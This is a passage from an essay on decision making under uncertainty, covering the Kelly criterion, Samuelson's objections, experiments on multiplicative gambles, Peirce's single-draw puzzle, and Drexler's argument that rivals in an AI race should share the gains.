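Ford and Kay (2023) argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the theory is traditional growth optimization "with a new metaphysical justification" and that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. In a *Reply* in the same journal, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, answered that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to work only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They said that their model operates where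 uncertainty is large and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory.

This answers the charge of triviality but makes the advice harder to justify. Almost everyone will prefer faster growth once a long run has removed nearly all the uncertainty, but when the uncertainty is still large, people need a reason to accept one spread of results over another, and their attitude to risk is the obvious candidate. A single decisive race averages away none of the uncertainty, so Ford and Kay have the stronger argument there.

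### The Copenhagen experiments

Meder and colleagues tested whether people adapt their bets when outcomes multiply their wealth instead of adding to or subtracting from it. Eighteen people took part on two days, starting each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched a series of images change their balance and learned what each image did. On one day the images added or removed fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied the balance by fixed factors. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles while in a brain scanner. They didn't see the results, and ten of their chosen gambles counted towards the payout.

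Growth maximizers should have a relative risk aversion of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average rise between the two days was 1.001. But only 25 of the 312 choices clearly separated linear from log utility. On those, participants made the choice that fits log utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day, so the additive day showed no sign of a preference for linear utility.

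Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis treated each choice as if its result were final, although participants were paid only their total at the end of the day. Multiplicative results are also harder to work out, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they can't judge. Either problem could make participants look more cautious on the multiplicative day even if they weren't maximizing growth.

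Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, gave 81 people 80 choices each and showed them the numbers. Some also saw a running clock. The clock made choices safer in the multiplicative game but had no visible effect in the additive one. The researchers took this as evidence that intuition favours growth. But the six people with the most money at the end won cash prizes, and a contest for the top places can reward risk-taking, so it isn't clear that the safer choices were better.

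In July 2026, Skjold and colleagues published the strongest test, a replication whose design and analysis they had registered in advance. They analysed data from 58 people, who each made 160 choices per session over two sessions. This time participants saw their balance change after every choice, and their payout was proportional to the final balance. All 58 were more cautious in the multiplicative session. The group estimates of risk aversion were 0.10 and 1.06, close to the predicted 0 and 1. Individual temperament still mattered, since people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other.

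The replication answers several of the earlier objections, but Peters and Hulme co-wrote it, and no independent team has repeated it yet. It is good evidence that people adjust their willingness to take risks within minutes, and it is evidence against any model in which each person applies one fixed utility function to the balance in every game.

The experiment doesn't show that the adjustment is wise. Doctor and colleagues cite research finding that people systematically underestimate exponential growth, so an intuition about compounding can be widely shared and still wrong. The participants were also playing for an average of about $75 on top of a fixed fee, and the experimenters had selected people who expected a steady income. The balance on the screen was much less than their total wealth, so bolder betting might have been reasonable.

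Participants in the replication also faced 160 gambles per session, over which good and bad luck could even out. If they had been offered only one gamble, the theory would not have clearly predicted what they would do, let alone given a reason why they should do it.

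## Samuelson's objections to maximizing expected log wealth

Arguments from long-run growth are hardest to defend for a single gamble. Paul Samuelson thought they failed even when a gambler makes thousands of bets and reinvests the winnings. He accepted what Kelly and Breiman had proved, but he denied that it determined how much anyone should stake.

### Nearly always ahead

In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), written almost entirely in words of one syllable, Samuelson begins by conceding that someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth over N bets will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He still wouldn't switch, because he prefers a strategy that suits his own taste for risk.

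Comparing two options requires looking at how much one beats the other by, as well as how often. Suppose a gamble pays $1 million 1% of the time and $100 otherwise. A sure $101 beats it 99% of the time, yet nearly everyone would choose the gamble.

Samuelson had made the general argument in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011). Being "virtually certain" to finish ahead, he argued, doesn't mean the Kelly gambler has the higher expected utility after any finite number of bets, or even comes close to it. His counterexample was a gambler whose utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root.

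### A bolder bettor on the 60% coin

Under square-root utility, quadrupling someone's wealth doubles its value to them. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed this function in the eighteenth century, and Bernoulli accepted it as an alternative to his logarithm. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, complains that people can abuse the freedom to choose a utility function to justify reckless behaviour. But square-root utility is only moderately risk-tolerant, with a relative risk aversion of 0.5.

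On one flip of the 60% coin, a bettor with square-root utility who stakes a fraction f of wealth maximizes

0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f)

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.3/√(1 + f) = 0.2/√(1 − f). Squaring and rearranging gives 9(1 − f) = 4(1 + f), so f = 5/13, or 38.5%. This stake is nearly twice the Kelly stake and just below the 39% stake at which long-run growth falls to zero.

Suppose this bettor and a Kelly gambler each start with $100 and bet on the same 100 flips. In a typical run, with 60 heads and 40 tails, the bolder bettor ends with $111 and the Kelly gambler with $749. The bolder bettor needs at least 65 heads to finish ahead, so the Kelly gambler finishes ahead 82% of the time.

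But the bolder strategy has the higher expected utility for someone whose utility is the square root of wealth. Because the flips are independent, the expected square root of final wealth is the product of the expected square roots for each round. Each round multiplies it by 1.0198 at the bolder stake and by 1.0150 at the Kelly stake. Over 100 rounds these factors compound to 7.11 and 4.45, so the bolder bettor's expected utility is about 1.6 times as high. To such a person, the bolder strategy is as good as a sure $5,050 and the Kelly strategy as good as a sure $1,979.

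The difference comes from lucky runs. More than half of the bolder bettor's expected utility comes from runs with at least 69 heads, which happen about 4% of the time. With exactly 69 heads, the bolder bettor finishes with about $164,000 and the Kelly gambler with about $29,000.

The disagreement grows as the game gets longer. After 1,000 flips, the Kelly gambler is ahead about 99.9% of the time. The typical Kelly fortune has grown more than 500-million-fold, while the typical bolder fortune has less than tripled. Yet the bolder bettor's expected utility, measured by the square root of wealth, is about 108 times as high. The Kelly strategy falls further short by this measure even as the Kelly gambler becomes more certain to finish ahead, which is what Samuelson meant by saying that the strategy never becomes a good approximation.

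A similar calculation gives the best stake on this coin for other degrees of caution. For a bettor with relative risk aversion R, it is (k − 1)/(k + 1), where k is 1.5 raised to the power 1/R. The table shows the results of 100 rounds, starting with $100.

| Relative risk aversion | Best stake | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | $0 | $8.3 billion | practically none |
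| 0.5 (square root) | 38.5% | $111 | $165,000 | 54% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 20% | $749 | $5,050 | 82% |
| 2 (minus one over wealth) | 10.1% | $455 | $739 | 94% |

The Kelly stake gives the highest median but not the highest mean or the best chance of a profit, so a gambler who cares about either of those has a reason to choose a different stake.

### One round or a thousand

The best stakes in the table are the same for one flip as for 100. Mossin (1968) explained why in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, and the reasoning is easiest to follow backwards from the end of the game.

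If the square-root bettor reaches the last round with wealth W, expected utility is √W multiplied by the expression above. The best f doesn't depend on W, so the bettor stakes 38.5% whatever W is, and expected utility at that stake is 1.0198√W. In the second-to-last round, the bettor therefore maximizes 1.0198 times the expected square root of wealth, so the best stake is again 38.5%. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

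With log utility, past wealth adds a constant to expected utility instead of multiplying it, so the best stake is again the same in every round. Mossin called such utility functions myopic because a bettor with one can treat each bet as though it were the last.

How much these bettors stake therefore depends on their utility functions, not on how many times they will bet. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 stakes 10.1% of their wealth even on a coin that will never be flipped again, while someone with linear utility stakes everything even if 1,000 flips remain. Learning that a gamble is unique gives neither of them a reason to bet more or less.

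Mossin's result depends on the results of successive bets being independent. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* confirms that, in that case, only logarithmic and power utility functions, including linear utility, let an investor choose each bet without considering later ones. When one result carries information about the next, only log utility does. So an investor who expects a good year to follow a good year can ignore future bets only if they have log utility.

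Other people's best bets depend on what they will be offered later. Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who needs $5 for the bus and has no other use for money. On its own, $2.50 is worth nothing to this person, but if a stranger at the stop offers an even chance of double or nothing, it becomes worth half as much as a ticket. A person with a fixed target should therefore care a great deal about how many chances to bet remain.

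Samuelson had already attacked the popular belief that repeating a favourable bet makes it safer. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* describes how he offered a colleague a favourable coin toss at lunch. The colleague refused but said he would gladly take 100 of them. If each toss wins $200 or loses $100, the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is less than one in 2,000, but the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000.

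In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson proved that a person who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to should also refuse the series. After 99 tosses, such a person would rather skip the last one, so the 100-toss series is no better than a 99-toss series, which is no better than one of 98, and so on down to none. The condition is demanding, and a colleague who would accept a single toss once he was a few thousand dollars richer could accept the series without contradicting himself.

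### Betting the Earth repeatedly

Bankman-Fried defended the top row of the table in an interview with Tyler Cowen, who offered him a bet with a 51% chance of a second Earth. He felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning that their utility should be linear in it.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Cowen also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing, and suggested that this would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered "not necessarily", because it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

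Bankman-Fried's answer is correct for someone with linear utility, even though repeated play almost certainly destroys everything. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, whatever has happened so far, so he had no reason to stop at any round, or to change his answer when told the bet would be repeated.

Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, concludes that people who dislike this policy over many rounds must also dislike it for one. That doesn't quite follow, because someone might value a second Earth as much as the first but care much less about a third or fourth, and so would play once and stop. But Demski is right that the fault, if there is one, lies in the utility function, and that adding more rounds doesn't correct it.

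The interview came up at Bankman-Fried's sentencing. Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, reports that he received 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. In an account of the sentencing reproduced by Cowen (2024) in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, the judge called him a man willing to flip a coin for the continued existence of life on Earth. The judge also said that the funds he had spent "were not his to use", a separate objection that would apply just as well if he had staked his customers' money according to the Kelly criterion.

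### Infinity at both ends

Bankman-Fried admitted to Cowen that expected-value arithmetic works well only while the numbers are finite. Log utility has the same problem, because it has no upper limit and falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.

Bernoulli used the logarithm to value the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected prize (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected prize is infinite, though few people would pay much to play. The expected logarithm of the prize is finite, and someone with log utility and no other money would value the game at $4.

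In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. Let the prizes be e², e⁴, e⁸, e¹⁶ and so on, or about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same as the prizes in the original game, so the expected logarithm is infinite. A log-utility gambler would give up any fortune, however large, for a ticket that pays $55 or less three times out of four. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, notes that every utility function without an upper limit has its own St Petersburg game.

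No casino could run this game, since the prize for a first head on the fifth toss is already about $79 trillion. That makes the objection unimportant for ordinary investors. It matters more when the prize is lasting dominance or the future of civilization, because there is no agreed limit on how much those could be worth.

An upper limit on utility would remove the problem but would also remove the case for a constant stake. Samuelson considered a gambler whose utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. This gambler's best strategy changes with wealth and is usually riskier than Kelly's when the gambler is poor and safer when the gambler is rich. A government that already has most of what it wants would then have a good reason to hold back, and one close to defeat would have a reason to gamble.

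The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so expected log wealth is the same for a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as for certain ruin. This is harmless in a casino, where a gambler can always choose an option with no chance of ruin. But if every option open to a competitor in an AI race carried some chance of losing everything, log utility would give all the options the same score.

If we assume that the loser keeps something, expected log utility can rank the policies again, but the advice depends on how much the loser keeps. Suppose a policy adds ten percentage points to the chance of defeat. If a defeated racer keeps 1% of its resources, the policy lowers expected log utility by about 0.46 compared with keeping them all. If it keeps a millionth, the reduction is about 1.38, three times as much. Few racers could estimate their remaining resources that precisely.

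### The replies from Kelly's defenders

Samuelson wrote three letters about the Kelly criterion to William Ziemba, who has long taught and advised investors on it. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) calls the objections "theoretically correct" but denies that the criterion's supporters ever claimed that it maximizes expected utility for people whose utility isn't logarithmic.

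Ziemba's own simulation supports Samuelson's warning that a long series of good bets can end badly. He simulated 1,000 gamblers who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, with an average return of $1.14 per dollar staked on every bet. With the full Kelly stake, the median gambler finished with $17,269, and 16.6% of gamblers multiplied their money more than a hundredfold. But 13% failed to make a profit, and the worst result was $18. With half the Kelly stake, the median was $8,043 and the worst result was $145. Under 5% failed to make a profit, but only one gambler multiplied their money more than a hundredfold.

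His remedy is to stake less than the full Kelly amount and spread the money across many independent bets. This brings him close to Samuelson, who suggested in their correspondence that half Kelly, or a utility of minus one over wealth, explained the data better. On the 60% coin, those two rules give stakes of 10% and 10.1% of wealth.

The remaining dispute is partly about words. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that one portfolio "does better" in the long run if its owner is certain to get ahead eventually and stay ahead. But Markowitz added that this need not make it the right choice for an investor with a finite life and bills to pay. His compromise is sensible, but it doesn't give someone facing only one gamble a reason to maximize expected log wealth.

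Edward Thorp, the mathematician who brought the Kelly criterion to blackjack, presents it as a middle course between betting everything, which leads to ruin, and making the smallest bets allowed, which minimizes both the chance of ruin and the expected gain. The Kelly stake of 20% avoids both extremes, but so do stakes of 10.1% and 38.5%. A gambler who picks 20% over those must already want the fastest long-run growth.

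Moontower Meta's *Fortune’s Formula on The Kelly Criterion* quotes Thorp's report that most investors liked the idea of maximizing growth once he had explained it. It also quotes a 1974 paper in which Robert Merton and Samuelson wrote, "It's a free country. Anybody can set up whatever criteria he wishes." In their experience, few people who understood the issues stayed interested in average compound return. Both sides offered only anecdotes, but both treated growth as something a person may or may not want, which was Samuelson's point.

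Thorp was also unusually well placed to reach the long run because he made about $80 billion worth of bets over thirty years. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the log strategy can come close to dominating after a moderate number of low-risk bets, but can take a very long time to do so with risky bets, of which business ventures are a typical example. A company founder is therefore less likely than a professional gambler to live long enough for the theorem to matter.

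### Is Kelly "just" log utility?

Two LessWrong posts from early 2021 discussed the same issue. In *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argued that people pay too much attention to the utility function and not enough to repetition. Anyone who reinvests loses money when equal percentage gains and losses alternate, and has to allow for that. He added that he had no real sense of his own utility function, but knew he wanted to act in ways he could repeat without risking ruin.

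Demski replied that a gambler with linear utility has no reason to mind such losses, because a few enormous gains make up for them. He then examined planning for the typical result. Suppose a player starts with $100 and bets half their money on each of 100 fair coin flips, and a winning stake comes back tripled. Each head doubles the player's money and each tail halves it. With exactly 50 heads, the player ends with $100. But 51 heads leave $400 and 49 leave $25, and each of these results is almost as likely as 50 heads. The two average $212.50, so a player who plans only for 50 heads overlooks this gain.

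Another commenter, John Wentworth, had observed that the Kelly rule also maximizes median wealth in the long run, as well as any other fixed quantile (the level that a given share of outcomes falls below). Demski thought these were poor goals in general. Someone who maximizes the median ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Maximizing the 2nd percentile instead fails when there is an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster, because every option then looks equally bad. This resembles the logarithm's problem when wealth can fall to zero, and it would affect a racer that can't avoid some chance of total defeat.

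Demski had hoped to rescue part of SimonM's case by showing that a long series of future bets might push almost any cautious person towards behaving as if they had log utility. Mossin's result ruled this out, since a bettor with square-root utility stakes 38.5% however many rounds are left. Demski still considered Kelly a decent rule of thumb because people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

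Samuelson has the stronger argument about what justifies the Kelly rule. SimonM's point about not knowing one's own utility function is still fair, and it supports using Kelly as a working habit for someone who bets often. The support is much weaker for someone deciding on one very large bet, who has both the time and the reason to think about what each outcome would be worth.

### When very unlikely events decide

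Expected utility has an awkward feature of its own over long horizons, as the 1,000-flip game suggested. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (March 2026) worked out how general it is in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. (This is Larry Samuelson of Yale, not Paul.) In their model, a decision-maker chooses once at the start, for example a fixed mix of stocks and bonds, and wealth then grows or shrinks by some factor in every period.

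As the number of periods increases, an unusual share of good periods becomes exponentially less likely, but its effect on final wealth grows exponentially. Eden and colleagues prove that, for investors with constant relative risk aversion, a single share of good periods comes to dominate expected utility. That share is higher than the typical one if risk aversion is below 1 and lower if it is above 1. It is the typical share, which Kelly planned for, only under log utility, where risk aversion equals 1.

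They also show that each of these investors behaves like a Kelly gambler with mistaken beliefs. On the 60% coin, the square-root bettor stakes 38.5%, as would a Kelly gambler who believed the coin lands heads 69.2% of the time. The more cautious investor's stake of 10.1% corresponds to a believed probability of 55.1%. In 1,000 flips, the chance of at least 692 heads is about one in a billion, yet those outcomes account for about half of the square-root bettor's expected utility.

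Fear of rare outcomes can change an investor's choice, just as hope can. In one of their examples, an investor is nearly risk-neutral when rich but dreads having almost nothing. Cash loses 3% of its value every period, while a stock gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the others. Without the dread, the investor would hold only the stock, which almost never leads to ruin over a long horizon because its typical growth is positive. With the dread, the investor holds 87% in the stock. The sequences of returns that account for this difference are so rare that someone studying actual market histories would probably never see one.

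An investor with constant relative risk aversion other than 1 would also refuse to give up any long-run growth, however little, for a perfect forecast of how often good periods will occur. The investor has already prepared for the one scenario that dominates the expected-utility calculation, and the forecast would almost always describe a different one. Eden and colleagues apply this to a government setting climate policy, which might give up some current consumption for better information but would not accept even a slightly lower permanent growth rate.

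Paul Samuelson argued that rare outcomes can matter too much to ignore. Eden and colleagues prove that he was right about what expected utility requires, then ask whether maximizing expected utility is rational over long horizons. They are open to the view that the theory is "stretched beyond plausibility" there, and leave the question for future work.

Their doubt gives Kelly's defenders a better argument than the claim that growth is everyone's true goal. A gambler facing 1,000 flips may reasonably plan for roughly 600 heads rather than base the stake on a one-in-a-billion run of luck. But this argument also depends on there being many flips. On a single flip, the square-root bettor turns $100 into $138 or $62, while the Kelly gambler ends with $120 or $80. None of these outcomes is unlikely, and preferring the first pair to the second is an ordinary taste for risk.

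## Judging a choice that can be made only once

A person's attitude to risk can determine how much to stake on a single coin flip, but only if that person already has a reason to care about the odds. In 1878 the American philosopher C. S. Peirce asked what that reason could be when there will never be a second flip. He imagined a man who must draw one card from either of two packs, one with 25 red cards and one black card, the other with 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings him eternal happiness, and a black card everlasting misery. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should draw from the mostly red pack, but he found it hard to explain why.

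### Peirce's answer and Putnam's objection

The problem came from Peirce's definition of probability as the proportion of cases in which a kind of inference turns out to be true. Someone who draws many times from the mostly red pack, expecting a red card each time, is right about 96% of the time. But this man will draw only once, and if he gets the black card, it won't comfort him that the same choice usually works. Wesley Salmon, in *The short run* (1955), thought that the significance of the whole theory of probability depended on solving this problem, because otherwise nobody could say "why it is useful to have knowledge of probabilities".

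A longer life wouldn't remove the difficulty, because everyone takes a finite number of risks and nobody can be certain that luck will even out by the end. Peirce concluded that people can reason soundly about chances only if their interests extend beyond themselves to an unlimited community, which includes future generations and any other beings we might exchange ideas with. A person who cared equally about everyone who ever faced such a choice would want them all to draw from the mostly red pack, since about 96% of them would then be happy forever. The man with the cards can reason soundly without being that generous, as long as he sees that such a person would be reasoning correctly and does the same.

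Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, found this unbelievable. He suggested that readers who dislike talk of immortality could imagine an easy death and a hard one instead. He said he would choose the better odds "first and foremost" to spare himself, without thinking of the good of mankind. He added that if long-run success were the only reason to follow the probabilities, people would have less reason to follow them as they neared death. Putnam thought that everyone ought to follow them even in a case that will never recur, but he could offer no deeper justification.

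*Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment* argues that Putnam misread Peirce, and distinguishes the attitude Peirce had in mind from both altruism and self-interest. That may answer the complaint about motives, but a decisive race raises a different problem. Peirce's answer works because other people draw from other packs, so good and bad luck even out across the community. If one race settles who dominates everybody, the community also gets only one draw.

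### Following the odds without a long run

Expected utility theory can be defended without appealing to a community or a series of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides arguments for the theory into those based on the long run and those based on representation theorems. A representation theorem starts with conditions that a consistent person's preferences should meet, and proves that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

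The best-known version, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four conditions. First, the person can compare any two gambles. Second, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Third, with those same preferences, some gamble that gives either A or C is exactly as good to them as B. Fourth, if they prefer A to B, they prefer any given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

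The last condition solves the card puzzle. Replacing 24 black cards in the mostly black pack with red ones, one at a time, produces the mostly red pack. Each replacement turns a 1-in-26 chance of misery into a 1-in-26 chance of happiness, so anyone who prefers happiness to misery should welcome all 24. Putnam could still ask why people should accept the condition, and there may well be no further explanation to give. But the condition is about a single draw, so it applies equally to someone who will never bet again.

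The probabilities also make sense without a long run of races. A government that gives itself a 60% chance of winning an AI race can mean that it is as confident of winning as it would be of drawing a red card from a pack in which 60% of the cards are red. It can't mean that it would win 60 out of 100 such races, because there won't be 100.

Putnam also doubted the first condition. He imagined a person torn between a religious life of self-denial and a life of pleasure. This person would prefer the life of pleasure with a beautiful and responsive lover to the same life with a plain and unresponsive one, but may not rank either against the religious life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such incommensurable goods as one of four main challenges to expected utility theory, along with unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A state's leaders may likewise be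 unable to rank foreign domination against a large risk of economic collapse. If so, they can't use the theory to choose between them until they have settled on a ranking.

Peirce's example is also unusually easy, because it has only two possible results. Every utility function that ranks happiness above misery favours the same pack, so the man's attitude to risk makes no difference. If he could also walk away and live an ordinary life, he would have to decide whether a 96% chance of eternal happiness is worth a 4% chance of everlasting misery, and reasonable people might disagree. A race looks more like this second version if the rivals could agree to share the gains instead of competing for all of them.

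### A lifetime of smaller risks

Some philosophers think that the long run should shape even a single choice, because each choice is one of thousands that a person makes. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) uses this argument against Lara Buchak's theory, in which a person can be cautious even if every extra dollar is worth the same to them. Such a person starts with the worst possible result and adds the possible improvements on it, but gives an uncertain improvement less weight than its probability.

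Thoma applies the theory to the coin toss that Samuelson offered his colleague, which wins $200 or loses $100. The worst result is a loss of $100, and there is a 50% chance of doing $300 better. A person who squares that probability treats it as only 25%, so they value the toss at −$100 + $75 = −$25 and refuse it. Yet the same person would accept a package of three tosses, and would value a package of 100 at more than $4,000.

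Buchak's theory therefore seems to make sense of the colleague's refusing one toss but wanting a hundred. Thoma objects that he already faced something like the hundred tosses, because people take small risks every day, such as choosing a faster but less reliable route to work or an unpredictable restaurant, and these choices together form one enormous package. A person who picks the best plan for the whole package and sticks to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, will take nearly every small bet that is favourable on average. The caution that Buchak's theory was meant to explain would then almost never show up in that person's choices.

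Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* reaches a similar conclusion about saving lives. Suppose that 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One treatment has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves none, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But if health agencies faced 100 independent outbreaks like this one, using the risky treatment every time would have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people overall. Zhao thinks that all but extraordinarily cautious people would want the agencies to do this, and that each agency should therefore use the risky treatment.

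This extends the series beyond one person's lifetime to everyone's decisions, much as Peirce did. An agency that will face only one outbreak might object that it can't control what others do. Zhao answers that the agency is in the same position as the others, so it would be making an exception for itself without grounds.

These arguments are consistent with Mossin's result that a bettor with square-root or log utility stakes the same fraction of wealth however many rounds remain. Mossin's bets grow as the bettor gets richer, but in Zhao's series each decision involves a similar number of lives while the total keeps rising. Each new risk therefore becomes small beside what earlier decisions have achieved, and people with square-root or log utility hardly mind small risks.

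Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, doubts that a good overall plan gives anyone a reason to accept the next bet. People can intend today to accept tomorrow's bet, but they can't make that choice until tomorrow. Someone like Samuelson's colleague wants all his later selves to accept their bets, but each day he prefers to refuse that day's bet. So he refuses them all, much as herders ruin a common pasture because each gains by adding one more animal.

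This seems too pessimistic for private savings, since many people stick to a long-term investment plan, as Thoma observes. It is more convincing for governments, because a president who accepts a large risk as part of a sensible thirty-year policy relies on successors who may never have agreed to it.

### When one gamble outweighs the rest

Even if people can commit to a plan, long-run arguments give little guidance on a gamble much larger than all the others. Thoma limits the conclusion to small stakes. Zhao excludes decisions whose stakes "swamp all others", and gives the example of an ordinary person who must choose between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million.

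In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson examines how long the series has to be. In one example, a donor can pay for an operation that will certainly cure one person of blindness, or fund lobbying that has a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101. Lobbying cures slightly more people on average. But a donor who judges totals by their square root would have to make the choice more than 2,500 times before lobbying became the better policy. With a logarithmic function, it would take about 5,000 choices.

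Wilkinson also shows that a long series of gambles can push a cautious person towards the option with the higher average, even when the gambles differ and are unrelated. But he finds that, however long the series is, high enough stakes will make that person choose the safe option again.

Suppose a health official expects to make 10,000 other decisions, each with an even chance of saving two people or nobody. Together they will save about 10,000 people. The official values outcomes by the square root of the total number saved, and must now choose between saving 40% of a threatened group for certain and an even chance of saving all of it. The gamble is better for a group of ten, and it remains better until the group reaches about 44,000, more than four times the number the other decisions will save. Beyond that, the safe option is better. With a million people at risk, the other 10,000 decisions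 barely affect the answer.

Wilkinson's real examples include Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons against Japan and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new kinds of wheat. He is surely right that if two theories of risk disagree about Hiroshima, that matters much more than their agreement about lunch and commuting, because people most need a theory of risk for decisions whose outcomes they can't average over many repetitions.

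No number of good choices about factories or roads would make up for losing a decisive race. So a racer can't dismiss caution as shortsighted, as Thoma and Zhao might when someone turns down a small favourable bet. A bold racer can't appeal to the long run either, because the race happens only once. How much risk to accept depends on how much the racer values each possible result.

### Drexler's case for sharing

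In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Eric Drexler used the shape of those values to argue that rivals should share the gains from AI. He expected AI to raise productive capacity enormously. The title, which he reused for a 2024 article restating the argument, refers to Pareto improvements, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose two parties each hold half of a world worth 1. If the total is fixed, either one can gain only at the other's expense. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15 and has a strong reason to fight. If the total instead grows a thousandfold with the same split, the other party rises from 0.5 to 100.

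The greedy party also has less to gain. Under log utility, which Drexler adopted for illustration, going from 0.5 to 500 adds 6.9 units of utility (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and going from 0.5 to 1,000 adds 7.6. Half of the new world therefore gives each party 91% of the benefit of having all of it. Trying to take the rest is likely to provoke a conflict, and Drexler concluded that it isn't worth the risk.

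### How good the odds would have to be

Suppose that each party can have 500 for certain if they agree to share. Alternatively, they can race. The winner gets 1,000, and the loser keeps the 0.5 it has today. If a racer's chance of winning is p and its utility function is u, racing is as good as sharing when

p × u(1,000) + (1 − p) × u(0.5) = u(500)

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of winning at which the racer should turn down the sure half:

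p = [u(500) − u(0.5)] / [u(1,000) − u(0.5)]

With log utility this is 6.91/7.60, or 91%. The table compares it with the results for other utility functions. The last column shows how the answer changes if the loser ends up with 50, a hundred times what it has today.

| Utility function | Relative risk aversion | Chance needed if the loser keeps 0.5 | Chance needed if the loser gets 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
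| Linear | 0 | 50% | 47% |
| Square root of wealth | 0.5 | 70% | 62% |
| Logarithm of wealth | 1 | 91% | 77% |
| Minus one over wealth | 2 | 99.95% | 95% |

(The winner gets 1,000 in both columns. If the loser's 50 came out of the winner's prize, a racer with log utility would need 78%.)

Two well-matched rivals each have about a 50% chance of winning, so both should prefer to share unless their utility is close to linear. With log utility, a racer needs to be ten times as likely to win as to lose, which means about a 91% chance of winning. At most one side can really have that chance, but both might believe they do. Two well-matched rivals with log utility would therefore both race only if both were badly overconfident. If both had linear utility, any overconfidence on each side would be enough.

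None of this depends on repetition, because the two parties divide the new world only once. Log utility matters only because it makes the second 500 worth much less than the first. A party could also be cautious in Buchak's way, for example by valuing every unit of resources equally but squaring the probability of winning. It would then need a 71% chance of winning all 1,000 to give up a certain 500. Thoma's argument would remove most of that caution from a long series of small races, but not from a single decisive one.

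How much the loser has left matters almost as much as the utility function. If defeat left a racer with a thousandth of what it has today, log utility would require a 95% chance of winning. If defeat left it with nothing, log utility would require certainty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A racer that expects its rival to be generous in victory has less to fear from losing. Promises to treat the loser well therefore make gambling on winning more tempting than settling for half, even though they sound as if they should calm a race.

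Even a party with linear utility should share if racing is likely enough to destroy the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, there is a 10% chance that the race leaves both sides with nothing, and each side otherwise has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 450 on average, compared with 500 for sharing equally. Drexler's warning about conflict therefore gives even a risk-neutral party enough reason to share, if it believes the danger is real.

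The example keeps the chance of winning fixed, but in a real race it would depend partly on how much each side spent. The example also treats the new wealth as arriving all at once, which matters a great deal.

### One large step or ten small ones

Drexler writes in a footnote to his 2024 article that the argument applies only if decision-makers face "what is in effect a single-step decision". He asks readers to imagine someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. Under log utility, every doubling is worth the same, but he points out that most people would care far more about doubling that income than about doubling a $100 million windfall that had already changed their lives. If the same is true of states and companies, they should be even more eager to share a thousandfold gain than log utility implies.

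But people get used to what they have. If growth is gradual, a party that has reached 500 may care as much about doubling it as it once cared about doubling 0.5.

Taking the expansion one doubling at a time also changes the arithmetic, even under ordinary log utility. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. Suppose each party starts with 0.5 and they can either share the growth from each doubling or race for it. In the first round, sharing gives each party 1, while a race leaves the winner with 1.5 and the loser with 0.5. A party with log utility needs only a 63% chance of winning to prefer the race. The figure is the same in every later round, because log utility depends only on proportions. A rival with a clear but modest lead might therefore gamble at any of the ten doublings, though it would have refused to gamble on the whole expansion at once.

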